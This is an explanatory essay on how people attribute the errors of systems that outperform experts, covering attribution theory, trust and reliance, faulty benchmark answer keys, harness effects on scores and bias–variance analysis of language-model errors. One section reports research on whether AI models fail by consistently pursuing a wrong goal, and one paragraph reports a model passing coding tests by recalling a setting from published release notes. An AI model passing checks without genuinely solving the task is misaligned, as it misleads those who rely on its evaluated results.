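# How people explain the occasional errors of systems that outperform experts

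## Attribution, trust and reliance

Some computer systems outperform experts but still make mistakes. For example, a system might diagnose chest X-rays correctly 98 times in 100, where experienced radiologists manage 90 (illustrative figures). When it gives a wrong answer, the doctor using it has to decide what that shows. The error may have been chance, in which case the system would get the same X-ray right on a second run. The X-ray may have been blurred, or the doctor may have entered the wrong age for the patient. Or there may be a kind of X-ray that the system cannot read.

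How a doctor should respond to an error by the system depends on whether it was bad luck or a sign that the system does badly on a particular kind of scan. Over 1,000 scans, the system makes about 20 errors and radiologists make about 100. If the system's errors are random, a doctor who goes back to radiologists after seeing one will end up with five times as many wrong diagnoses. But suppose 40 of the scans show children, and the system misreads half of those and none of the others. It is still 98% accurate, but the doctor should send the children's scans to a radiologist, who would misread about 4 of them (assuming radiologists do as well on children as on adults), and keep using the system for the other 960. A doctor who attributed the first error to bad luck would keep using the system for the children's scans too.

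Which explanation of an error is correct is a separate question from which one people choose. Tests on the system can distinguish chance from a lasting inability, but finding out what its users believe requires studying people. Fritz Heider, the Austrian psychologist who began the study of attributions (the causes people assign to outcomes), saw that everyday explanations matter even when they are mistaken. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* quotes his 1958 argument that anyone who wants to explain social behaviour must deal with common-sense psychology "regardless of whether its assumptions and principles prove valid".

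### How people sort causes

Heider first developed the idea of attribution to explain how people perceive objects. In his 1920 doctoral thesis, as Malle and Ickes recount in *Fritz Heider* (2000), he asked how perceivers get from what reaches their senses to the thing that caused it. When a watch ticks, for example, only vibrating air reaches the eardrum, yet the listener hears a watch. Heider answered that people work back from effects to the lasting properties of the thing behind them, and he called this process "attribution". He later extended the idea to people. This history makes it more reasonable to apply the idea to machines, though the classic experiments asked participants to explain other people's behavior.

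Weiner (2018), looking back on decades of attribution research, argues that people look for causes mainly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected, as when a car will not start. An error from a system that is nearly always right fits that description well.

Heider's basic division was between causes within the person and causes in the environment. For the X-ray system, a flaw in its design lies inside the performer and a blurred scan lies outside. Bernard Weiner and his colleagues argued in 1971 that this was not enough, because some causes last and others come and go. They sorted the four explanations they thought most common for success and failure accordingly:

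| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the performer** | Ability | Effort |
| **Outside the performer** | Difficulty of the task | Luck |

The table became famous, but Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, rejected its assumption that each cause has a fixed place on the dimensions. Ability can grow with learning, laziness can be a lasting trait, and some people think of luck as something a person has. He kept the dimensions, which by then included a third, controllability. Tiredness and lack of effort are both internal and temporary, but a person can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to be less tired. Weiner points out that it also matters who has the control, since a student cannot control a teacher's unfairness but the teacher can. Similarly, the doctor controls the age typed into the X-ray system, while only the manufacturer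 can do anything about a gap in its training.

What people expect to happen next depends on how stable they think the cause is, rather than on whether it is internal or external. Julian Rotter's earlier theory had tied expectations to the internal–external split, because people revise their expectations much more after success or failure at a game of skill than at a game of chance. But skill is stable as well as internal, and luck is unstable as well as external, so Rotter's comparison could not separate the two dimensions. Weiner listed a dozen studies in which changes in expectation were associated with the perceived stability of the cause. He conceded that none was definitive alone, but found their agreement compelling. In one of his everyday examples, customers who blame a product's failure on a bad company expect more trouble and want their money back, while those who blame a bad shipment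 are content to exchange the item.

The doctor therefore learns little about whether the error will recur by asking only whether the fault was "in the system". A badly adjusted hospital scanner is outside the system but will keep producing errors until someone fixes it, while a random element in the system's own calculations may do no harm on the next run.

Another possible dimension is how broad a cause is, and it may be the most important one for systems that outperform experts. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale proposed it in 1978. A pupil who fails at mathematics may blame a poor head for mathematics or low general intelligence, which would affect many other things too. Weiner found the distinction sensible but did not yet accept it, because no study had shown that ordinary people sort causes this way. A system that cannot read children's scans has a lasting but narrow fault. Someone who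 does not distinguish "lasting" from "general" could easily conclude from that fault that the whole system is poor.

### Three kinds of evidence

Sorting causes does not identify which one was at work. The American psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people identify the cause roughly as an experimenter would, by noticing which conditions the effect varies with. *The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) later drew this work together. His model uses three kinds of evidence. *The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) put them into plain sentences for an experiment, including one about a man called John who laughs at a comedian. Each kind of evidence has a counterpart for a system that has made an error.

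| Evidence | About John | About a system |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Has he almost always laughed at this comedian before? | Does it fail again on the same input? |
| Distinctiveness | Does he laugh at hardly any other comedian? | Does it succeed on other tasks, or fail there too? |
| Consensus | Does almost everyone laugh at this comedian? | Do other systems fail here too? |

McArthur gave 64 male Yale undergraduates sixteen events, such as John laughing at a comedian. Each came with evidence about whether other people responded the same way, whether the person responded this way to other things, and whether he had done so before. Each kind of evidence could be high or low, which made eight combinations. The students said whether the cause was the person, the stimulus (here, the comedian), the circumstances or some mixture. A control group of 23 read the events without the evidence.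 When students read that John always laughs at this comedian and at nearly all others, but hardly anyone else laughs at this one, they attributed the event to the person in 86% of their answers, against 24% in the control group. When they read that everyone laughs at this comedian and John laughs at no other, they attributed it to the comedian in 61%, against 18%. They were more likely to attribute it to the circumstances when they read that John had almost never laughed at this comedian before.

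On the whole, people can use the evidence much as Kelley thought, but they don't use it evenly. What other people do (consensus) had the least influence on whether McArthur's students blamed the person or the stimulus. The students also gave too little weight to low consistency. A lasting trait is a poor explanation when someone has almost never reacted this way before, but the students still chose it more often than McArthur thought logical.

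The control group, which had no evidence to go on, leaned towards blaming the person even for ordinary events such as "George translates the sentence incorrectly". For that event and three others like it, 35 answers blamed the person alone and 3 blamed the stimulus alone, while more than half of all answers blamed circumstances or a mixture of causes. McArthur could see no logical reason for this leaning, since difficult sentences are common, and concluded that people are "black-box theorists" who look for causes inside whoever acted. If they do the same with machines, they will tend to blame a lone error on a defect in the system rather than on a difficult question. Her experiment cannot settle that, since every actor in it was human. As she noted, it also cannot show whether people look for evidence unprompted, because she gave it to the other participants.

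Kelley's model needs care when applied to a system that is right 98 times in 100. The pattern that led McArthur's students to blame the person so readily includes failing at nearly everything else, which such a system does not do. If the system has a real weakness, it will usually fail every time on this scan but read most other scans correctly, and other systems will read this scan correctly. Given the corresponding pattern, McArthur's students named the person and the stimulus together more often than the control group did (35% against 23%), which she interpreted as a specific habit towards that one stimulus. For the doctor, this is the right sort of answer but an incomplete one, because it leaves open whether the system has trouble with one odd scan or with all scans of children. To find out, the doctor has to ask about similar tasks rather than other tasks in general.

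Few users have all three kinds of evidence. The doctor has seen one error, has not rerun the scan and has no second system to compare it with. In *A closer examination of causal inference*, Orvis, Cunningham and Kelley (1975) assumed that people expect evidence to come in familiar patterns, each associated with one kind of cause. That would help explain how someone can feel sure of a cause from a single piece of evidence.

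### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how operators work with machines, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, so a doctor who follows the X-ray system's answer relies on it, one who ignores the answer does not, and one who checks it first is somewhere in between. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse trust with the other things that affect behaviour, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill.

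In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Attributions affect the beliefs at the start of this sequence. Lee and See distinguish trust based on the machine's past results from trust based on how it works, which people mostly have to infer from those results. A doctor who takes an error as a sign that the system never learned to read children's lungs has reason to think worse of how it works, while a doctor who traces the same error to a mistyped age does not.

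Reliance can change while trust stays the same, because other factors also affect reliance. A doctor with sixty scans to read in a morning may stop checking the system's answers without trusting it any more than before. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is not worth the effort. Trust can also fall without changing reliance. After a bad error, the doctor may think less of the system but still prefer its reading to their own. Lee and See also cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, even though they reported preferring the automated one. Questionnaires about trust are therefore weak predictors of what people will do with the system's next answer, and it is hard to infer people's trust from their behaviour.

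### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two ways of going wrong their usual names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, and they name false alarms as a common cause. (They kept a separate word, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without proper regard for the people left working with the result.)

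Lee and See give examples of both overreliance and underuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Discomfort may contribute to such reactions. One process control operator said he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy away from them. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) accepted earlier findings that operators often underuse automated aids and also often overrely on them.

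Lee and See connect misuse with trusting a machine more than its performance warrants, and disuse with trusting it less. Trust is calibrated when it matches performance. But reliance depends on more than trust, so an overworked doctor, for example, can misuse a system that they do not much trust.

People can also easily see misuse where there is none. A doctor who accepts every answer from the X-ray system will let through about 20 errors in 1,000 scans, and each will look in hindsight like one the doctor should have caught. But if the errors are random and nothing in the scans reveals which answers are wrong, accepting every answer is still the best policy for a doctor whose only alternative is a radiologist who is right 90% of the time. Accepting every answer would be misuse if, for example, the system got half of the children's scans wrong.

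## What can lie behind an apparent error

When a doctor and the X-ray system disagree about a scan, the mistake is probably the doctor's, because the system is right more often. The doctor may well conclude that the system got it wrong. Until someone checks, the system's reading is only an apparent error, meaning an output that someone judges wrong, whether or not it is.

### Whose mistake was it?

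Suppose each scan poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether it shows pneumonia. The doctor is right 90% of the time and the system 98% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the system does no worse on the scans that the doctor misreads. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116

In 1,000 scans, the doctor and the system disagree on 116, and the system is right on 98 of those, or 84%. A doctor who judges the system by their own readings will think it errs 11.6% of the time, when its actual error rate is 2%. They will also miss the system's errors on the 2 scans (0.2%) that both misread, because they see no disagreement there.

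A doctor who marks this way can never find out that the system is better than they are. Even an infallible system would disagree with them on 10% of scans, and they would count each disagreement as the system's error. If the manufacturer cut the system's real error rate from 2% to 0.1%, the apparent rate would fall only from 11.6% to 10.1%.

Real errors are rarely independent, since a blurred scan is hard for everyone, but this makes little difference to how often the system is right when it and the doctor disagree. If all 20 of the system's errors fall on scans that the doctor also misreads, they disagree about 80 scans and the system is right about all of them. If none do, they disagree about 120 and the system is right about 100 (83%). The overlap has a large effect on how many of the system's errors the doctor cannot see, which could be anything from none to all 20.

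The 84% is an average, though, and it can be badly wrong for a particular kind of scan. If the system misreads half of the 40 children's scans and none of the 960 adults' scans, and the doctor is equally good at both, they again disagree about 116 scans in all, and the system is again right about 98. But 96 of the disagreements concern adults, and the system is right about all of them. The other 20 concern children, and the doctor is right about 18 of those.

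The doctor's accuracy also varies from scan to scan. Some scans are so clear that the doctor would read 999 in 1,000 of them correctly. If the system is still right only 98% of the time on these, the doctor is right in about 95% of the disagreements. The calculation therefore applies to cases where the doctor's only evidence against the system is a judgement less reliable than the system's. It gives no reason to doubt that the system has made an error when anyone can verify it, as with a wrong sum.

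### Faulty answer keys

Researchers who test AI systems usually mark the systems' answers against an answer key instead of one person's opinion. But the keys are written by people, who can make mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes automatic tests that the model never sees. OpenAI released the set in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with bad descriptions or unfair tests. The research institute Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on the set. Its *SWE-bench Verified* estimated that 5–10% of the problems were still faulty.

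Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that at least 59.4% of these problems were extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model, because of serious faults in the tests or the description.

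Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer who fixes the bug but calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One problem about a mathematical function describes one bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

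OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only problems that o3 often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty, and the best models were failing only 19%. OpenAI sells models that customers compare on this test, so it has an interest in blaming the test. But anyone can look up the examples it gives, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

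Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports an even higher rate of faults in the institute's own benchmark. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, which typically take a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark.

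Finding a fault in a question does not prove that the system would have answered a sound version correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the institute found faults in two problems of the hardest tier earlier that year. One fault was in the grading program, and when Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was in the wording of the problem. Epoch AI corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it, and the rest failed again.

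Faulty answer keys account for a larger share of a system's apparent errors as the system improves. Suppose 5% of the questions on a test have keys that count every response as wrong, including the right one. If a system is right 70% of the time, about a tenth of the answers marked wrong are right. If it is right 99% of the time, the figure is 83%. So a user who studies the few remaining failures of an excellent system to learn its limits will mostly be looking at mistakes in the test.

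Answer keys can also be too lenient and miss real errors. OpenAI recommended the test SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its endorsement after a review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random problems from the test, in which the most common fault was leniency. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so neither checked the feature. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected many that passed the tests, though maintainers can also reject working code for other reasons, such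 as its style.

Models can also pass tests for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered a setting from the project's published release notes. The tests required this setting, but the problem description did not mention it. A model that has memorised the answers will appear more capable than it is, so its failure on a new problem of the same kind will seem surprising.

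### Faults in the set-up

Sometimes the system's answer really is wrong, but because of how someone set the system up. A simple example is a doctor typing in the wrong age. A less obvious one came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

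The low score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers watched the model play, it "didn't appear too bright". It spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The researchers then examined the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

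OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The scores at several settings of reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers) were:

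| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning did. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also admits that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol had played with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

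Whether the lower score shows a limit of the system depends on what counts as the system. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different companies. The harness supplies everything needed to solve each game and lets the model write notes to itself, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should manage with that. On this view, Astra failed games because it did not write good enough notes, which is a weakness in Astra. If the system is the product a customer uses, with its memory switched on, the same failures are almost no evidence of how it will perform for the customer. Neither definition is wrong, but anyone who uses a failure as evidence should check that it came from the set-up they will use. A programmer who builds on the model and leaves the memory settings off has reason to expect the lower score.

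This kind of fault is easy to mistake for a lack of ability because it is outside the model but persists between runs. Rerunning a game with the same harness produces the same poor play, so someone has to change the set-up and keep the game the same to find the fault. Similarly, scores on SWE-bench Verified improved significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its own testing software and limits in February 2026. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some have tests that need internet access, for example.

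### Chance failures, isolated faults and capability gaps

Once the doctor has ruled out their own mistake and a fault in the set-up, three possibilities remain. A chance failure varies from run to run, so the system usually succeeds if given the same input again. An isolated fault recurs on one input but not on similar ones. A capability gap means the system fails far more often on tasks that share some feature than on other tasks.

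| | Same scan, run again | Other scans with the same feature | Scans without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance failure** | Usually right | Usually right | Usually right |
| **Isolated fault** | Wrong again | Usually right | Usually right |
| **Capability gap** | Often wrong again | Often wrong | Usually right |

A single error doesn't show whether a system fails at random or always fails on certain cases. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, and another always fails on a particular 2% of scans and never on the rest. The probability of an error on a random scan is 2% for both, so seeing one error gives a doctor no reason to change their mind about which system they have.

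A second run on the same scan is much more informative. The system has a 2% chance of failing again if failures are random, but is certain to fail again if the cause is fixed. A second failure therefore multiplies the odds of a fixed cause by 50. If the doctor had thought a fixed cause only 10% likely, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds become 50 to 9 after the second failure, a probability of about 85%. After a third failure, the probability is above 99%. If the second run succeeds, the doctor can rule out a cause that makes the system fail every time.

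Real systems also fall between these extremes. A system might fail on one scan in half of its runs and on another in a tenth of them, and the doctor would need many runs to tell the two apart. Each run also has to be a new attempt, which it isn't if a chatbot's first answer is still in the conversation. Some systems always give the same output for the same input, so running them again adds no information. The doctor can instead make a change that should not matter, such as cropping the scan slightly, and see whether the answer changes.

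The calculation also assumes that the doctor knows the answer was wrong. If they know only that they disagree with it, a rerun can mislead them badly, because the system will usually repeat a right answer too. After one disagreement, the odds are 98 to 18 that the system is right. If the second run gives the same answer, those odds rise to about 96 to 0.4 if the system's errors are random, and stay at 98 to 18 if they are fixed. In either case, the repeated answer is not evidence against the system, though the doctor may feel they have caught it making the same mistake twice.

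Rerunning the scan cannot distinguish an isolated fault from a capability gap, since both can make the system fail again. The doctor needs to test new scans that share the suspected feature. Suppose the failed scan was a child's, and the doctor wonders whether the system fails on half of all children's scans or only 2%, the same rate as on other scans. A failure on one new child's scan would favour a gap by 25 to 1. A success would favour an isolated fault by only about 2 to 1, because a system with the gap would still get half of children's scans right. Ten successes in a row would favour an isolated fault by more than 800 to 1.

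The hardest part is identifying which feature of a case explains the error. A misread scan may be of a child, come from an old machine and show a rare disease. If all the new children's scans also come from the old machine, more errors will not show whether the patient's age or the machine matters. The doctor would need some children's scans from a new machine and some adults' scans from the old one.

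Looking at many features creates a different problem. Suppose the doctor tries 20 features, none of which makes any difference, and tests ten new scans for each. There is about a 28% chance that at least one group will contain two or more failures, which looks like an error rate of 20% or more. The doctor should therefore test any feature found this way on further scans before concluding that it matters. Even a gap that passes this test shows only where the system fails, and does not necessarily show that the system lacks understanding.

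### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much of a system's error repeats. Run the system many times on the same question. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a program estimates a patient's age from a scan, and the patient is 40. A program that always estimates 50 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 10² + 0 = 100. A program that estimates 30 half the time and 50 half the time has no bias, because its average estimate is correct, but its variance is 100, so its mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. Both are off by ten years every time, but averaging repeated estimates would reduce the error only for the second program.

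The formula also works for answers that are either right or wrong. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the target is 1. A system that fails on a question with probability p has an average score of 1 − p, so its bias is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The squared bias plus the variance is p² + p(1 − p) = p, which is the failure rate.

Two systems that are both wrong 10% of the time can differ in how much of their error is variance. Suppose the first fails each question on one attempt in ten. Its error is then 0.01 from squared bias plus 0.09 from variance, so 90% of it is variance. Suppose the second always fails the same tenth of the questions and never fails the rest. Its bias is 1 on the questions it fails and its variance is 0 on every question, so its error over the whole test is 0.10, all from squared bias.

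The share of error that is variance therefore shows whether failures vary or repeat, but not whether a failure is an isolated fault or part of a capability gap, because a gap can appear as either bias or variance. For example, the X-ray system is weak on children's scans whether it always fails on the same half of them or fails half the time on each one. Its error on them is all bias in the first case, and 0.25 bias plus 0.25 variance in the second.

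### How errors change as AI models reason for longer

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this decomposition to large language models. They worked mostly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, and were interested in AI safety. They wanted to know whether future systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would appear as variance. Their measurements are also relevant to any error that a user might attribute to chance.

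The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and a set of questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples shown before each question, so "variance" there includes both randomness in the model and the effect of irrelevant changes to the input.

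The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, the variance share was higher for questions on which the models reasoned for longer on average. In programming, the researchers measured length by the number of actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although its accuracy was about the same. A user who gets a doubtful answer after unusually long reasoning therefore has more reason than usual to try again.

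Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, slightly lowered the variance share. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to notice and correct its mistakes, but the companies do not publish how these settings work.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of those errors due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Separately, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the size of these models increased.

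The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group and the bias did not change. In the example of the two systems that are wrong 10% of the time, averaging nine answers would reduce the first system's error from 0.10 (0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance) to 0.02, and leave the second system's error at 0.10.

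If the X-ray system fails at random on 2% of runs, the doctor could run each scan three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce errors from 20 in 1,000 scans to about 1. If the system always fails on the same 20 scans, voting won't help. Using three different systems may not solve this, because larger models tend to make similar errors even when different companies built them, according to research that Hägele and colleagues cite. They also note that combining attempts is often impractical when a system acts in the world, since it cannot undo the first attempt and try again.

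The results have two limitations. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have since come out. The researchers also assumed that the answer keys contained no mistakes. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer appears to have a large bias. OpenAI found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, one of the tasks used, and these probably account for some of the consistent failures.

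### Objections to the measure

The paper drew a lot of criticism, both for its conclusions about AI safety and for the measure itself. One complaint was that the measure captures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a squared bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this measure, but it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would be perfectly coherent.

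One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken program and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The team had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to another. In the revised summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues explain that they deliberately used the variance share to separate what errors look like from how often they happen. That is a fair answer if readers also have the error rate. The doctor can use the variance share to judge whether a rerun is likely to help, but needs the error rate to judge whether it is worth the trouble.

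Other critics thought the main finding was obvious, because models make more slips on harder tasks and nobody would expect them to become more consistently wrong. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question is a good reply, because the difficulty is the same. The comparison does not explain why the longer attempts vary more, and the researchers say they did not investigate the mechanism.

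The critics had a stronger case about model size. The paper's summary stresses that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but one critic pointed out that in most of the experiments the variance share stayed the same or fell as models grew. A member of the team replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. Neither is strong evidence about large systems. One was a survey in which 15 people drew up and ranked lists of animals, people, organisations and AI models. The other used models with at most 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thousands of times fewer than the largest Qwen3 model tested. The revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and the variance share as inconsistent.

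Another objection was that the term "variance" covers failures with different causes. An AI system working on a long task may lose track of an instruction given at the start. It may never look up a fact it needed, although it could have. Or it may have all the relevant information and weigh it wrongly. The critic proposed a test. If repeating the instruction just before the decision prevents the failure, the system had lost track of it. If giving the system an explicit way to ask for more information prevents the failure, the system had not looked for what it needed. Failures that persist after both changes would come from how the system weighs what it knows. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the variance in long tasks, but had not run the test.

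If that guess is right, many failures that look like chance have a cause that someone could remove. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly had trouble with the puzzle games because the harness kept deleting what the model had worked out. In that situation, changing the settings so that the system keeps the information it needs would be more effective than running it again and hoping for a better result.

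## The causes people name when a system errs

A doctor who wants to know why the X-ray system misread a child's scan could run the scan again or test the system on other children's scans. A busy doctor may do neither and just assume a cause. Classic research on how people explain success and failure suggests the doctor will blame bad luck, because the system is usually right. But research on automation suggests the doctor will see a lasting fault in the system and overlook temporary causes.

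### Why a good record might excuse an error

In *Causal attributions for success and failure in relation to expectations of success*, Feather and Simon (1971) gave participants a test of ten anagrams that required five right answers to pass. They made some participants confident and others doubtful by controlling how well these participants did on practice anagrams, and sorted the rest by how confident they already felt. They varied the test's difficulty so that half passed and half failed. Participants then rated how far ability, effort, task difficulty and luck had caused their result. Those who failed after expecting to pass blamed bad luck more, and lack of ability less, than those who had expected to fail.

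These participants were explaining their own results, so vanity may have played a part. But people can reasonably think this way without vanity. *Attributing the causes of group performance* recounts Miller and Ross's 1975 argument that most people, especially college students, have a long history of success, and so can logically infer that their successes come from something in themselves and their failures from outside. A doctor could reason the same way about a machine with a good record.

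*An Attributional Approach for Educational Psychology* (Weiner, 1976) adds that people judge ability mainly from past results, and consider someone very able if they succeed where everyone else fails. If people judge machines the same way, a system that correctly reads scans that radiologists misread will seem very able. A doctor who uses it will attribute an error to bad luck and, because luck changes, expect the system to perform as well as before. The doctor will explain the next error the same way, so they could take a long time to notice that the system misreads children's scans.

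Luck is rarely the first cause people think of. In his 1985 article, Weiner listed the leading explanations for success in ten studies, some of which let people answer freely. Luck was among the top four in only two of them, and he reports much the same results for failure. People may rate luck more highly after a surprise, as Feather and Simon found, but not mention it unless asked.

### Why a machine's error might look lasting

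van Maanen (2010), in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*, describes an experiment that he ran with Kees van Dongen and Lisette de Koning at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They started from a well-known bias in how people judge each other. People tend to blame circumstances for their own mistakes and character for other people's, partly because they know more about their own circumstances. The user of a decision aid (a program that gives advice) often can't see that its data were poor or that the situation was unpredictable. The researchers therefore expected users to make fewer excuses for the aid than for themselves.

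Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people pay too much attention to automation's errors because they expect it to be almost perfect. If so, high expectations make errors more damaging, whereas in the anagram test they led people to excuse errors.

Both effects are possible, because an occasional error is consistent with expecting a system to be usually right but not with expecting it never to be wrong. The timing of the error also matters. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is a good one, which errs on 2% of scans, and a 5% chance that it is a poor one, which errs on 20%. If it gets the first scan wrong, the probability that it is poor rises to 34%. If the same error follows 20 correct answers, the probability is less than 1%. A sensible doctor could therefore blame an early error on the system's ability and a late one on luck. But the 20 correct answers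 should reassure the doctor only about the kinds of scan they included. If all 20 scans were of adults, they are little evidence of how well the system reads scans of children.

People may also make fewer excuses for machines because fewer are available. When a person fails, others can say that the person was tired, in a bad mood or not really trying, and would do better tomorrow. None of these excuses applies to an ordinary computer program. The remaining excuses are passing circumstances, which the user often can't see, and luck, which people seldom mention.

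### How users rated the causes of an aid's errors

In the TNO experiment, 79 college students tried to predict the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. The sequence repeated a pattern of five numbers, but the researchers had randomly changed a tenth of it so that nobody could predict it perfectly. A decision aid suggested a number each time and was right about 70% of the time. After 40 practice trials, each student completed two blocks of 100 and saw the correct answer after every trial. About half the students made their own prediction before seeing the aid's, and the others saw the aid's first. To stop students expecting perfection, the researchers told them that software and people were both right about 70% of the time, depending on training.

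After each block, students rated how far three kinds of cause explained the aid's errors and their own. The scale ran from −3 (absolutely not) to 3 (absolutely). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cause | Aid's errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Uncontrollable | −0.85 | −0.26 |
| External | −1.09 | −0.79 |

As the researchers predicted, students were less willing to blame temporary or uncontrollable causes for the aid's errors than for their own. The difference for external causes was not statistically significant.

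On average, students rated temporary causes for the aid's errors almost exactly at the middle of the scale, neither accepting nor rejecting them. That is far from seeing a permanent defect. They also didn't dismiss the errors as random, although the researchers had made the aid err at random.

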